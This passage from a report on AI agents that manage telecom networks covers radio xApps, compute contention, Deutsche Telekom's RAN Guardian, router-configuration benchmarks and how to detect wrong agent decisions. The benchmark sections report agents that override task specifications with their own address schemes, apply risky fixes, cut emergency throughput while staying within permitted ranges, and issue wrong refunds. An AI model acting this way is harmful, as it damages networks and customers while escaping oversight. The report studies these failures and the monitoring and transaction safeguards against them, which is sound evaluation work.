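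GENESIS produced a working version in 226 minutes for $102.91. In five simulated runs at each speed, ordinary handovers failed once at 60 km/h, three times at 120 km/h and every time at 200 km/h, while conditional handovers always succeeded. The test on real radios used a modem on a cart pushed by hand across the lab, so the high-speed results come only from simulation.

The agents also wrote an xApp to stop devices from bouncing between two cells. Whenever a device returns to its previous cell within 10 seconds, the xApp raises the signal advantage required for another move by 1 dB. In simulation, the bouncing stopped after five increases, when the other cell's signal had to be 12 dB stronger, or about 16 times as strong. The rule as described only ever raises this margin, so it could eventually keep devices in a poor cell when a much better one is available. But the rule is short and fixed,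 so an engineer can find such a flaw by reading the code before the network uses it, which isn't possible with a model's future decisions.

GENESIS has six planned functions. Three of them, for optimizing a network, discovering new methods and securing the software, have not yet run from start to finish.

### When the model slows down the radio

The models in these tests ran on their providers' servers. Running a model on the base station's own processor would require less equipment and keep the data local, but the model and the radio would compete for computing time.

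*Control-Compute Governance in Agentic AI-RAN* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using a small computer with one graphics processor. The processor ran Qwen2.5-7B and also decoded noisy radio signals with an error-correcting code.

Decoding one block of data took a median of about 175 microseconds when the model was loaded but idle, and about 1.4 milliseconds, eight times as long, during continuous inference. A radio slot in this network lasts 500 microseconds. Without inference, 99.9% of decodes took less time than that, but only 6.9% did during continuous inference. The slowdown occurred even with light traffic, as the radio link was set to only 1 Mbps.

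Even an agent that always made the right decision could have disrupted the radio by taking too long to compute it, because this delay did not depend on the content of the model's answers.

The agent's decisions can also change the radio's workload. If the agent chooses a faster data encoding, each slot may contain more blocks to decode, which leaves less computing time for the agent's next decision.

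Xia and colleagues propose a set of rules, which they call a control-compute contract:

- Before each model call, software calculates how much of the processor the model can use without making the radio late. It repeats the calculation whenever the radio's workload changes.
- If a model call has to wait, the controller can reuse the last action that passed verification, as long as the action is still valid.
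- Before a new action takes effect, software estimates the workload it will create. If the radio couldn't keep up, the software slows down or stops the model first.

The operator's requirements always take precedence, so an agent can't gain computing time by proposing actions that merely make its own work easier.

Xia and colleagues tested the contract in a simulation based on the measured decoding times, with a budget of 2 milliseconds per decode. When the model could use the whole processor at any time, up to 20.7% of active slots exceeded the budget. The contract kept this figure below 0.9%. Adjusting the model's share of the processor to the most recently observed workload was less effective, with a peak of 10.2%, because the observations lagged by a second.

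The 0.9% comes largely from a setting in the contract. The software gives the model as much of the processor as it can while keeping each decode's chance of finishing on time at 99%. At 2,000 slots per second, 0.9% is still 18 late decodes per second of continuous traffic, compared with 414 at the peak without the contract. An operator could choose a stricter setting, but the agent would then take longer to decide.

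Under the contract, the average time from the start of a model call to the resulting action was 3.1 seconds at the lightest workload and 12.6 seconds at the heaviest. Always reserving enough computing time for the radio's worst case gave an average of 13.2 seconds, so the contract's large speed advantage in a quiet cell nearly disappears in a busy one.

The timing of the model's slowdown also matters. In one simulated case, an action raised the workload from one block per slot to four while the model was using the whole processor. Slowing the model before applying the action delayed the action by only 0.1 seconds and led to 32 late decodes in two seconds. Applying the action first and reacting to the observed workload led to 2,201, more than half of all slots in that time.

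Xia and colleagues measured the slowdown on a real radio link but tested the contract only in simulation. The simulation assumed that a valid earlier action was always available and that the load from decoding stayed as measured. That load may drift, and they haven't yet measured how much an agent's decisions improve with more computing time. When a decision already takes several seconds, running the model on a separate computer may be simpler, since it avoids competition for shared hardware and adds only a short network delay.

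### What operators let agents do

Deutsche Telekom plans to extend its agents from the radio network to the whole network but will still require human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*). Its agents already carry out other changes on their own. RAN Guardian, which the company built with Google's Gemini models, has been live in Germany since November 2025.

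RAN Guardian prepares the mobile network for large public events. One agent searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic and recommends improvements. A third makes those improvements, for example by reallocating resources or changing the configuration. These jobs take minutes or longer, so the agents don't need to keep up with the radio's fast loops.

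In *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, a company statement from early 2026, Geelen reports that RAN Guardian triggered over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February Carnival season, it identified about 130 large events and checked the 611 mobile sites that served them. Only five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events.

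At the launch, Geelen wrote that work which used to take about an hour now took a few minutes, while the company's later statement gives a reduction from hours to around a minute. Neither statement gives the number of actions that had no effect, made service worse or had to be reversed, so the figures don't show how often the system's decisions are right.

At an industry forum in 2025, Deutsche Telekom senior vice president Ahmed Hafez said the company's agents choose from a finite list of safe actions and log what they do, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*. People review the results and can stop the agents at any time. For most actions, the company lets the agents decide.

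A finite list rules out invented commands, but an action that is safe in one situation can be harmful in another. AgentRAN's throughput agent stayed within its permitted range and still cut the camera's throughput below the emergency minimum. A rule that requires approval for critical changes has the same problem, because putting a cell to sleep may be routine on a quiet night and critical during an emergency. The rule therefore has to depend on the network's state as well as the type of command.

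Human approval is practical at RAN Guardian's pace, since 100 actions in a month is about three a day. It wouldn't work for A1GENT's xApps, which can propose new actions every second. There, a person can approve the policy and its limits in advance, but code has to check each action.

Other uses are less advanced, or operators have said less about them. Deutsche Telekom announced that RAN Guardian would expand to other European countries, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia. It also developed MINDR, a system to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks, and planned the first production releases for later in 2026. RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations* quotes Arash Ashouriha, another senior vice president, who expects new capabilities every six to nine months.

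*Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Deutsche Telekom's partnership with OpenAI had moved from pilot to production in several areas, including network automation. The move to production doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI's models change live network settings without approval. Telefónica Deutschland has completed a proof of concept in which agents draw up 5G slices, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*.

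*Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes agents across the industry as analysing data, finding faults and recommending actions. Letting them make and carry out operational decisions without people is a longer-term goal, though RAN Guardian already does so for a narrow set of tasks. Pearce also reports that TM Forum, an industry association, wants to "turn trust into proof", which would require operators to be able to prove what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits.

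RAN Guardian's agents document their own actions and results. In GENESIS, hooks that the model doesn't control record every tool call. These records are better evidence of what happened, because an agent that misunderstands its own action may also describe it wrongly. Neither kind of log can fully establish why a model chose an action, since its stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the choice.

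## Configuring routers: end-to-end success and unintended damage

An agent that configures routers usually has minutes to make a change, so speed matters much less than it does in TCP or radio control. But success is harder to judge, because the paths traffic takes depend on how all the routers behave together after the change. A router rejects commands it can't parse and carries out the others, even if traffic then doesn't take the paths the operator wanted.

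### An accepted command that breaks another route

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of a test run in which an agent undid one of its own settings with a command the router accepted. The example here is a simplified version.

Four routers form a ring in which Core connects to Aria and Brick, and both connect to Eason. They use RIP, an old routing protocol in which each router picks the path with the lowest metric, normally the number of hops. Two networks, X and Y, are behind Core. Aria can reach each of them through Core with a metric of 1, or through Eason and Brick with a metric of 3.

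The operator wants to keep Aria's traffic for X off the direct link. Core has an offset-list, a rule that adds 5 to the routing metric Core announces to Aria for X, so Aria takes the long path. The operator then asks the agent to do the same for Y, and the agent adds a second offset-list on the same interface.

| | Direct cost to X | Aria's path to X | Direct cost to Y | Aria's path to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
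| Before the change | 6 | via Eason | 1 | direct |
| After the change | 1 | direct | 6 | via Eason |
| Intended result | 6 | via Eason | 6 | via Eason |

The command worked for Y. But the interface holds only one offset-list in each direction, so the new list replaced the old one, and traffic for X went back to the direct link. The router reported no error, and a ping to X would still succeed, so finding the fault would require checking the route itself. The agent should have added Y to the existing list.

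In the recorded run, the agent checked its routes, found the collision and repaired it, using 19 of its 20 allowed turns. It checked the right route because X was one of its own goals. If another engineer had set up the rule for X months earlier, the agent would have had no instruction to check that route. Such harm to a service that a change wasn't supposed to touch is called collateral damage.

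### 480 tasks on emulated routers

Liu and colleagues built 96 task templates from vendor manuals, tutorials and community exercises. The templates cover static routes, routing protocols (RIP, OSPF and BGP), label-based forwarding (MPLS) and tunnels. They generated five tasks from each template by changing addresses, interfaces or other settings, for a total of 480 tasks.

The agent works on emulated routers that run a vendor's own software. It can read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait, or submit the result. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, for example whether a route uses the required next hop. The agent passes a task only if every test succeeds.

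Four models attempted all the tasks with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 3,840 runs. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported rates, shows how often the agent was wrong when it submitted its work as finished.

| Model | Reasoning | Average test score | Tasks passed | Wrong submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | on | 45.7% | 9.4% | 83% |
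| Qwen3 32B | off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3 32B | on | 72.8% | 42.1% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 93.3% | 79.4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | on | 86.2% | 73.8% | 20% |

The best agent failed about one task in seven, although its average test score was 96.1%. It also had trouble recognising success. In about 113 runs it used up its 20 turns without submitting, and in about 58 of those the network already passed every test. An agent that keeps changing a correct configuration could break a live network.

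Reasoning made DeepSeek V4 Pro perform worse because of a problem with the format of its actions. In 38 runs it submitted without trying to configure anything. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, received an error because the interface allows only one, and then ended the run. A line of code that rejects any submission made before a configuration attempt would at least have kept these runs going.

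Judging agents by how closely their commands matched a reference answer would have been misleading. On a 0-to-1 measure of textual overlap, Qwen3 8B without reasoning scored 0.508 but passed 4.6% of tasks. The best agent scored only 0.796, because different commands can produce the same correct behaviour.

The kind of protocol had surprisingly little influence on test scores. Across the eight settings, this broad category typically explained 5.7% of the variation, while the narrower topic and template explained 37.5%. Differences between tasks from the same template explained 56.7%. An agent can therefore solve a task with one set of addresses and fail with another, so one successful OSPF change is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

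Liu and colleagues describe four main types of failure:

- The agent lacks knowledge of the protocol. Asked to combine several RIP routes into one, an agent used a workaround from other protocols, which didn't produce the combined route and disturbed existing RIP settings.
- The agent keeps checking without acting. In a BGP task, one agent repeatedly inspected its neighbours and routes but never finished setting them up.
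- The agent gives up after an error, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did.
- The agent changes the task. One replaced the specified 192.168.x addresses with its own 10.x scheme. The result was consistent in itself but wrong for that network.

Ordinary code could catch the last type by rejecting any command that overwrites an address given in the task, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

The tests can also miss unintended damage, because they check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it. An agent could pass while leaking routes or cutting off a network outside the task. The 85.2% is therefore an upper limit on how often the best agent completed these tasks without causing harm.

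### Failures that take several turns

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) studied what happens when an agent responds to its own mistakes. It tested four models on five tasks, one using RIP, two using OSPF and two using BGP. Each run could last up to 100 turns or 30 minutes.

| Model | Successful runs | Runs with a meltdown | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.7% | 12.4 |
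| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 12.0% | 29.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.7% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.3% | 24.0% | 6.3 |

GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of the RIP runs (9 of 15), 13.3% of the OSPF runs (4 of 30) and 16.7% of the BGP runs (5 of 30). These counts are consistent with 15 repetitions per task. The paper gives 25, but 75 runs per model over five tasks is 15 per task. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

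A run counted as a meltdown if the agent did any of the following:

- repeated the same command at least four times in a row
- issued at least three destructive commands among any five
- spent more than 25 turns with almost no progress
- ran ten diagnostic commands in a row
- submitted a result that scored below 0.30

A single-turn configuration test could also detect a poor submission, but the other patterns only appear over several turns. GPT-5 had the most meltdowns and the most successes, partly because it attempted more. Llama 3.3 usually stopped before a loop could develop.

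OSPF was hard because its settings depend on each other. Routers need correct addresses before they can join an area (a group of routers that share a detailed map), and they need matching areas before they can exchange routes. A wrong address makes all the later checks fail, and an agent that misreads those failures may delete area settings that were correct. On the OSPF tasks, all four models typically met about a quarter of the requirements before they began to undo their progress.

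Repeating a correct command can also disrupt routing. One OSPF configuration in the paper first stops all interfaces from contacting neighbours, then re-enables the one that needs to. This does no harm on an unconfigured router, but if an agent applies the same lines again later, the router may briefly lose its neighbour and the routes learned from it. The configuration is the same before and after, so comparing the two would not reveal the disruption.

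### Correct, safe and fast

A harmful step on the way to a correct result needs its own measurement. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, therefore scored agents on three things:

- Correctness means that the final state matches the goal.
- Safety means that the network meets all the task's constraints after every step.
- Latency is the time or number of steps the agent needs.

In one test, five agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, tried to plan data-centre capacity, repair routing faults and correct the rules that control which services in a computing cluster may communicate. Their average correctness was 24%, and even the best agent stayed below 60%.

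Agents with similar correctness could differ in safety. In the cluster tasks, a GPT-4o agent that alternated between reasoning and acting looked about as correct and safe as one of the Qwen agents on 150 problems, but it was noticeably less safe on 2,000. GPT-4o agents tended to apply risky fixes, while other agents often did nothing even when a safe fix existed.

The larger test reduced sampling error. If the true rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is 8 percentage points with 150 problems and about 2 with 2,000.

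What counts as safe depends on the task. In the routing tasks, a configuration command that fails to fix the fault lowers the safety score even if it does no damage. A repair succeeds if every machine can ping every other, so deleting all the router's firewall rules could look like a good repair. On a network that has to keep some machines apart, deleting the rules would be a serious breach. The cluster tasks have a better test, which checks that connections are blocked where they should be as well as that the others work.

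Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on capacity planning. It got over 96% right at each of three difficulty levels when its 2,000 training examples covered all of them. When the examples covered only the middle level, it was perfect at that level but failed on the hardest problems, although its safety score fell less.

### One task, several interfaces

In these benchmarks, the agents mostly wrote commands or code themselves. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, asked whether an agent does better when it works at a higher level. They kept the task, the network, the model and the information available to it the same, and changed only the interface through which the agent acts. The paper defines these levels:

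| Level | What the agent works with | Protection added | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Any command in a router's shell | None | Yes |
| A1 | Free-text configuration commands from a permitted set | Blocks other commands and protects management access; saves snapshots the agent can restore | Yes |
| A1+ | A1 with a list of forbidden commands | Blocks specific commands known to be destructive | Yes |
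| A2 | Structured settings for one device | The device validates a draft before using it | No |
| A3-T | A structured request for a whole service | Software applies the change across devices, tests it and undoes it if it fails | Yes |
| A3-R | A central record of how the network should be | Software keeps finding and correcting differences from the record | No |
| A4 | A3-T and A3-R combined | Both of the above | No |

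A3-T and A3-R are alternatives, so neither ranks above the other. Bracciale and colleagues say that commercial network controllers from Cisco, Nokia and Juniper already work at A4.

A1 introduces prevention and manual recovery. A2 adds validation before a change takes effect, using the existing standards NETCONF and YANG. The agent edits a draft called the candidate configuration, and the device checks it before committing it, or making it active. With a "confirmed commit", the device returns to its old settings unless it receives a second confirmation in time. This helps if a change cuts off the connection the agent needs to repair it.

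A2 protects one device at a time. Many services need matching changes on several, which is where the transactions of A3-T come in. A transaction either makes a whole set of changes or leaves none of them in place. Suppose a customer wants a tunnel between sites at two routers, R1 and R2:

1. The agent fills in a structured request with the customer, the two sites and their address ranges. Code rejects the request if a field is missing or has the wrong type.
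2. A program called the transaction manager turns the request into commands and applies them to R1 and then R2.
3. It sends a test packet through the new tunnel.
4. If the packet arrives, the change stays. If R2 doesn't respond or the packet is lost, the program removes the settings it added to R1.

With only a shell, the agent would have to notice the failure on R2 and work out how to clean up R1. If it ran out of turns first, R1 would still have its end of the tunnel configured.

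*Agentic Transaction* (2026) gives a general form of this rule. An agent's changes commit only if they meet the task's conditions and preserve every invariant. Otherwise, the software rolls them back or takes new actions to cancel their effects. On a network, neither method can recover packets lost in the meantime.

### What changed with the interface

Bracciale and colleagues used an emulated network of 11 routers and 12 end machines that already carried services for other customers. The first task was to set up a new service, and the second was to change the network of a customer with 25 sites by adding two sites, moving two and removing one. They repeated the setup task with injected faults that caused packet loss and isolated some devices.

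| Task | Level | Completed | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New service | A0 | 4 of 20 | not listed | not listed |
| New service | A1 | 7 of 20 | not listed | not listed |
| New service | A1+ | 11 of 20 | not listed | not listed |
| Changes to 25 sites | A0 | 0 of 6 | 40 | about 375,000 |
| Changes to 25 sites | A3-T | 6 of 6 | 3 | about 42,000 |
| New service with faults | A0 | 0 of 4 | 25 | 127,000 |
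| New service with faults | A1 | 2 of 4 | 25 | 228,000 |
| New service with faults | A1+ | 1 of 4 | 25 | 239,000 |
| New service with faults | A3-T | 4 of 4 | 5.5 | 35,000 |

The clearest result comes from the 25-site task, where the agent always succeeded through A3-T and never through the shell. If the interface made no difference, each of the six pairs of runs would be equally likely to favour either level. The chance that all six favour the same one is

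2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031

so luck is an unlikely explanation. The differences between A0, A1 and A1+ could still be due to chance.

A3-T used about a ninth as many tokens as the shell runs, but the comparison is uneven. Every shell run reached the 40-step limit without finishing, so nobody knows how many tokens a completed run would have used. The A3-T figure also leaves out the work of writing and testing the transaction manager, which people did once in advance.

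The results with faults are harder to interpret because there were only four pairs of runs. Even a 4-to-0 split would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. It is also unclear whether the faults made the task harder for the shell agent, since at its fault-free success rate of 20%, it would fail all four runs 41% of the time.

The test also shows little about rollback, because all ten A3-T runs succeeded and none needed it to leave the network clean after a failed change. A simpler explanation for A3-T's good results under faults is that it sends its changes over a separate channel. The faults disturbed the customer-traffic network, which the agents at lower levels had to probe to choose their next command.

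### No collateral damage in 88 runs

No run at any level damaged another customer's service. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to agents giving up when they got stuck instead of making drastic changes, and to each customer having a separate routing table, so a mistake in one table couldn't spread to another. The forbidden commands in A1+ made no difference to safety because there was no damage to prevent.

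Separate tables don't protect everything that customers share. A firewall may keep one list of rules for all customers, and a command that empties the list would affect all of them. In the RIP example, the two routes shared one offset-list slot on an interface. Bracciale and colleagues plan to test services that share state in this way next.

By the 3/n rule, 88 runs without damage put the damage rate below about 3.4% if all levels are equally safe. The ten A3-T runs alone are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The paper's target for a network operator is about one damaging run in 100,000, and showing that a system meets it would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

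The damage score also seems to leave out harm to the customer whose network the agent was changing. On the 25-site task, the shell agent completed about 85% of the required connections and then stopped. If the plan connected every pair of the final 26 sites, it called for 325 connections, and about 49 were missing. The customer would probably not consider this failure safe. An all-or-nothing transaction is meant to prevent this outcome.

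### Which part of the interface helped?

A3-T differs from the shell in several ways at once, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Bracciale and colleagues say so themselves. Each difference could plausibly matter:

- Structured requests rule out syntax errors and leave fewer decisions to the model.
- The transaction manager already contains the right commands in the right order, so the model doesn't have to work them out.
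- Validation catches a change that the routers accepted but that doesn't work.
- Rollback removes the remains of a failed attempt, so the next one starts from a known state.
- The separate channel keeps working when customer traffic doesn't.

The list of forbidden commands, introduced in the step from A1 to A1+, was the only change tested by itself. Completion rose from 7 to 11 of 20, but that difference is well within chance, and there is no obvious way that blocking commands would help an agent finish. To separate the effects of the other mechanisms, researchers could run A3-T with rollback switched off, without the test packet, or over the same channel as the lower levels. The planned follow-up will vary the channel.

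The stored procedure probably explains much of the gap. At A3-T, the agent solved the 25-site task in three steps because a single request can trigger all the necessary commands. Smart-TCP uses the same division of labour.

It also has the same weakness, since exact execution doesn't correct a wrong request. If the agent names the wrong site, the request still has the right format, the commands are correct and the test packet arrives, so the transaction commits the mistake. To catch this, someone has to compare the request with what the operator asked for.

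A structured interface also can't express a change its designers didn't foresee. The RIP task, for example, would need a field for route costs. Bracciale and colleagues expect lower levels to do better on tasks such as tuning routing protocols, but they haven't tested this yet. The safest interface may therefore cover mainly routine services, and a web form could replace the model for those if customers are willing to fill it in.

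### Does the interface matter more than the model?

ANI-Gamut didn't test this because it used a single model, which the paper doesn't name. Liu and colleagues instead kept the interface fixed and varied the model, and pass rates ranged from 4.6% to 85.2%. Changing either the interface or the model can evidently turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. But the two studies used different tasks, so the effects can't be compared. A direct test would run several models at each level. Bracciale and colleagues predict that weaker models will benefit most.

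Other experiments suggest that the interface has a large effect. In OperAID, a benchmark that Bracciale and colleagues cite, read-only diagnostic tools raised an agent's success rate at repairing a 5G core network from 11% to 61%. *From fragmented benchmarks to an interoperable format for evaluating network LLM agents*, a set of slides from the internet standards body IETF, reports on an interface with ready-made actions for network experiments. Over four tasks, agents used 81% fewer tokens and 47% less time with it than with the raw programming interface.

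A stronger model could narrow the gap in completion, since it would make fewer mistakes at the shell. But it still couldn't guarantee that a half-finished change gets undone, because an agent can't clean up after its session crashes or reaches its limit. A transaction manager that runs separately can undo the change in those cases.

### What an emulated network leaves out

All four benchmarks use emulated or simulated networks, which is the responsible way to test agents that might cause an outage. The emulators run real routing software or Linux networking, so they catch many mistakes that a text comparison would miss. But the networks are small. Bracciale and colleagues' network held thousands of configuration items, while a large production network has an estimated 100,000 to a million. More existing services mean more chances for a collision like the one in the RIP example.

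The ANI-Gamut network also used only fixed routes, so a bad change couldn't spread from router to router through a routing protocol. Some of the worst real outages happen that way or through similar chain reactions. Zhou and colleagues cite Meta's October 2021 outage, when a faulty change to backbone routers cut communication between data centres and took the company's services offline worldwide.

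Damage also goes unrecorded unless a test checks for it. An appendix to ANI-Gamut mentions 38 invariants in the check of the starting network. If the experiment used the same set, it would have missed any damage those invariants don't cover. The final check takes place after the agent has finished, so it misses a service that failed for 20 seconds and then recovered. To find such interruptions, researchers would have to send traffic through every existing service throughout the run and record what was lost.

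## Detecting a wrong decision before it takes effect

Software can't recall a packet or undo a reset, so it has to catch a wrong decision before the action reaches the network. It can prompt the agent for a confidence estimate, use a second model to evaluate the step, or run a deterministic check.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A missed error is a wrong decision that a detector lets through, and a false alarm is a correct decision that it flags. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. Its detector flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the correct ones.

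| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All decisions | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The error rate among decisions that go through falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But more than two thirds of the alarms are false, because there are 99 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones. Stopping every flagged decision blocks 198 correct decisions for every 90 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does at least 2.2 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop.

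When an agent makes fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false. If only 0.1% of decisions are wrong, then in 10,000 decisions the same detector catches nine errors, misses one and raises about 200 false alarms. Only 4% of its alarms are real, so stopping on every alarm is worthwhile only if a wrong decision is at least 22 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop.

Missed errors also accumulate over a session. If the first agent misses an error in about 0.1% of decisions, and misses are independent, a session of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of containing no missed errors.

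### Four measures of reliability

An agent's average accuracy doesn't show whether anyone can tell its good decisions from its bad ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore scored agents from 0 to 1 on four other properties:

- Consistency is high if repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
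- Robustness is high if accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is high if the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is high if the agent rarely breaks rules, such as the rule against cancelling a booking without permission, and does little harm when it does.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

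The study first appeared in February 2026. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or code, and τ-bench has 26 airline customer-service tasks with verified answers.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

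(2p − 1)^2

A task scores 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes out of five, and 0.04 for three. The February version wrongly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The final version corrects this and closes several loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers, for example on websites that host copies.

An agent that always fails gets the maximum score for outcome consistency. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages both benchmarks, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents.

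Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Models released since May 2026 may do better.

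Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because most agents were already close to the maximum on robustness and their overall score had little room to rise. The test of failing tools also exposed agents to few failures. It adds a fault to 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudo-code the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees a fault on about 2% of calls.

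Recent models are clearly safer than earlier ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Ordinary code could catch many of these errors, for instance by rejecting any refund larger than the original payment.

### Same prompt, different output

Rabanser and colleagues turned random sampling off where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting. Live websites and simulated customers may also have behaved differently from run to run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this variation in the environment by using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

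Even with sampling off, identical inputs can produce different outputs because the server's batch changes the order in which numbers are added, which changes how they are rounded. For example, a computer that keeps about 16 digits calculates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1.

When a batch has many requests, each processor core can add up whole sums by itself, but when it has few, the server may split one sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then add the partial results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this change with batch size as the main cause of nondeterminism. It rejects the common explanation that cores finish in a random order, since the same batch gives the same result every time.

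The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, with sampling off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the company fixed the order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

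In a separate speed test on an eight-billion-parameter model, the fixed order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. The 61.5% in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* is this increase in time, which corresponds to a 38% loss of throughput. The same paper describes LLM-42, a project that guarantees repeatable output only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown depends on how many do.

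*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding should therefore rarely change a model's answer when the model is nearly certain of a routine protocol step, but it might when the model gives dropping and forwarding a packet similar probabilities.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested this with medical agents. When the server was also handling other traffic, 4 of 12 test settings produced more than one output in 20 attempts, though the outputs differed in wording but gave the same medical orders. Each setting produced only one output when the server handled one request at a time.

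An engineer who replays a failed decision may get a different answer, even with a fixed random seed, because the seed controls only the random draws. The log therefore has to include the original output as well as the prompt.

### Asking the agent how confident it is

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A useful rating needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the agent is right on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that it reports lower confidence when it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help find the errors.

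Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude. The tracker measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 agents average between 0.54 and 0.75. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Even 0.75 is too low for a good detector. If the ratings for correct and wrong decisions follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 90% of the errors also flags about 63% of the correct decisions. In the example with 10,000 decisions, that is about 6,200 false alarms instead of 198.

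The τ-bench results are more relevant to networks because τ-bench agents, like network agents, take consequential actions under fixed rules. Most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, though 26 tasks are too few for precise scores.

The agents also gave their ratings after finishing the task, when any refund had already gone out. A detector in a control loop would need a rating before each action, and this study doesn't show how well that would work.

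### A second model as judge

A second model can look for mistakes that the agent didn't report. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in this role on 1,000 runs in which agents searched for information, called software functions or served customers. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable. Every later step that depended on a wrong one also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake.

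The experts gave the same label 89.1% of the time before they discussed their differences. The next table shows how often some of the models agreed with the final labels, and how often they located the first wrong step or recognised that a run had none.

| Judge | Reasoning | Step labels correct | First error correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | on | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | minimal | 78.3% | 55.0% |
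| Kimi K2.5 | on | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | off | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 30B (2507) | on | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | off | 54.4% | 42.1% |

By the paper's counts, about 63% of the steps were correct, so a program that labeled every step as correct would get that share of the labels right. Llama 3.3 70B did worse. Newer models would probably beat all of these scores.

The first error matters most in a control loop because a detector that catches it could still prevent the later ones. Even the best judge failed to identify it correctly in about a third of runs. The models that Fan and colleagues examined lost a further 11 to 22 percentage points of accuracy on the longest quarter of runs.

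The judges called steps correct too often, and they found neutral steps especially hard. Fan and colleagues describe several typical mistakes:

- Judges overlooked small factual errors or broken rules in long texts.
- They accepted steps that repeated a failed action without changing anything.
- They missed subtle faults in tool calls, such as bad syntax or the wrong tool.
- They rejected correct steps because of rules that didn't exist.

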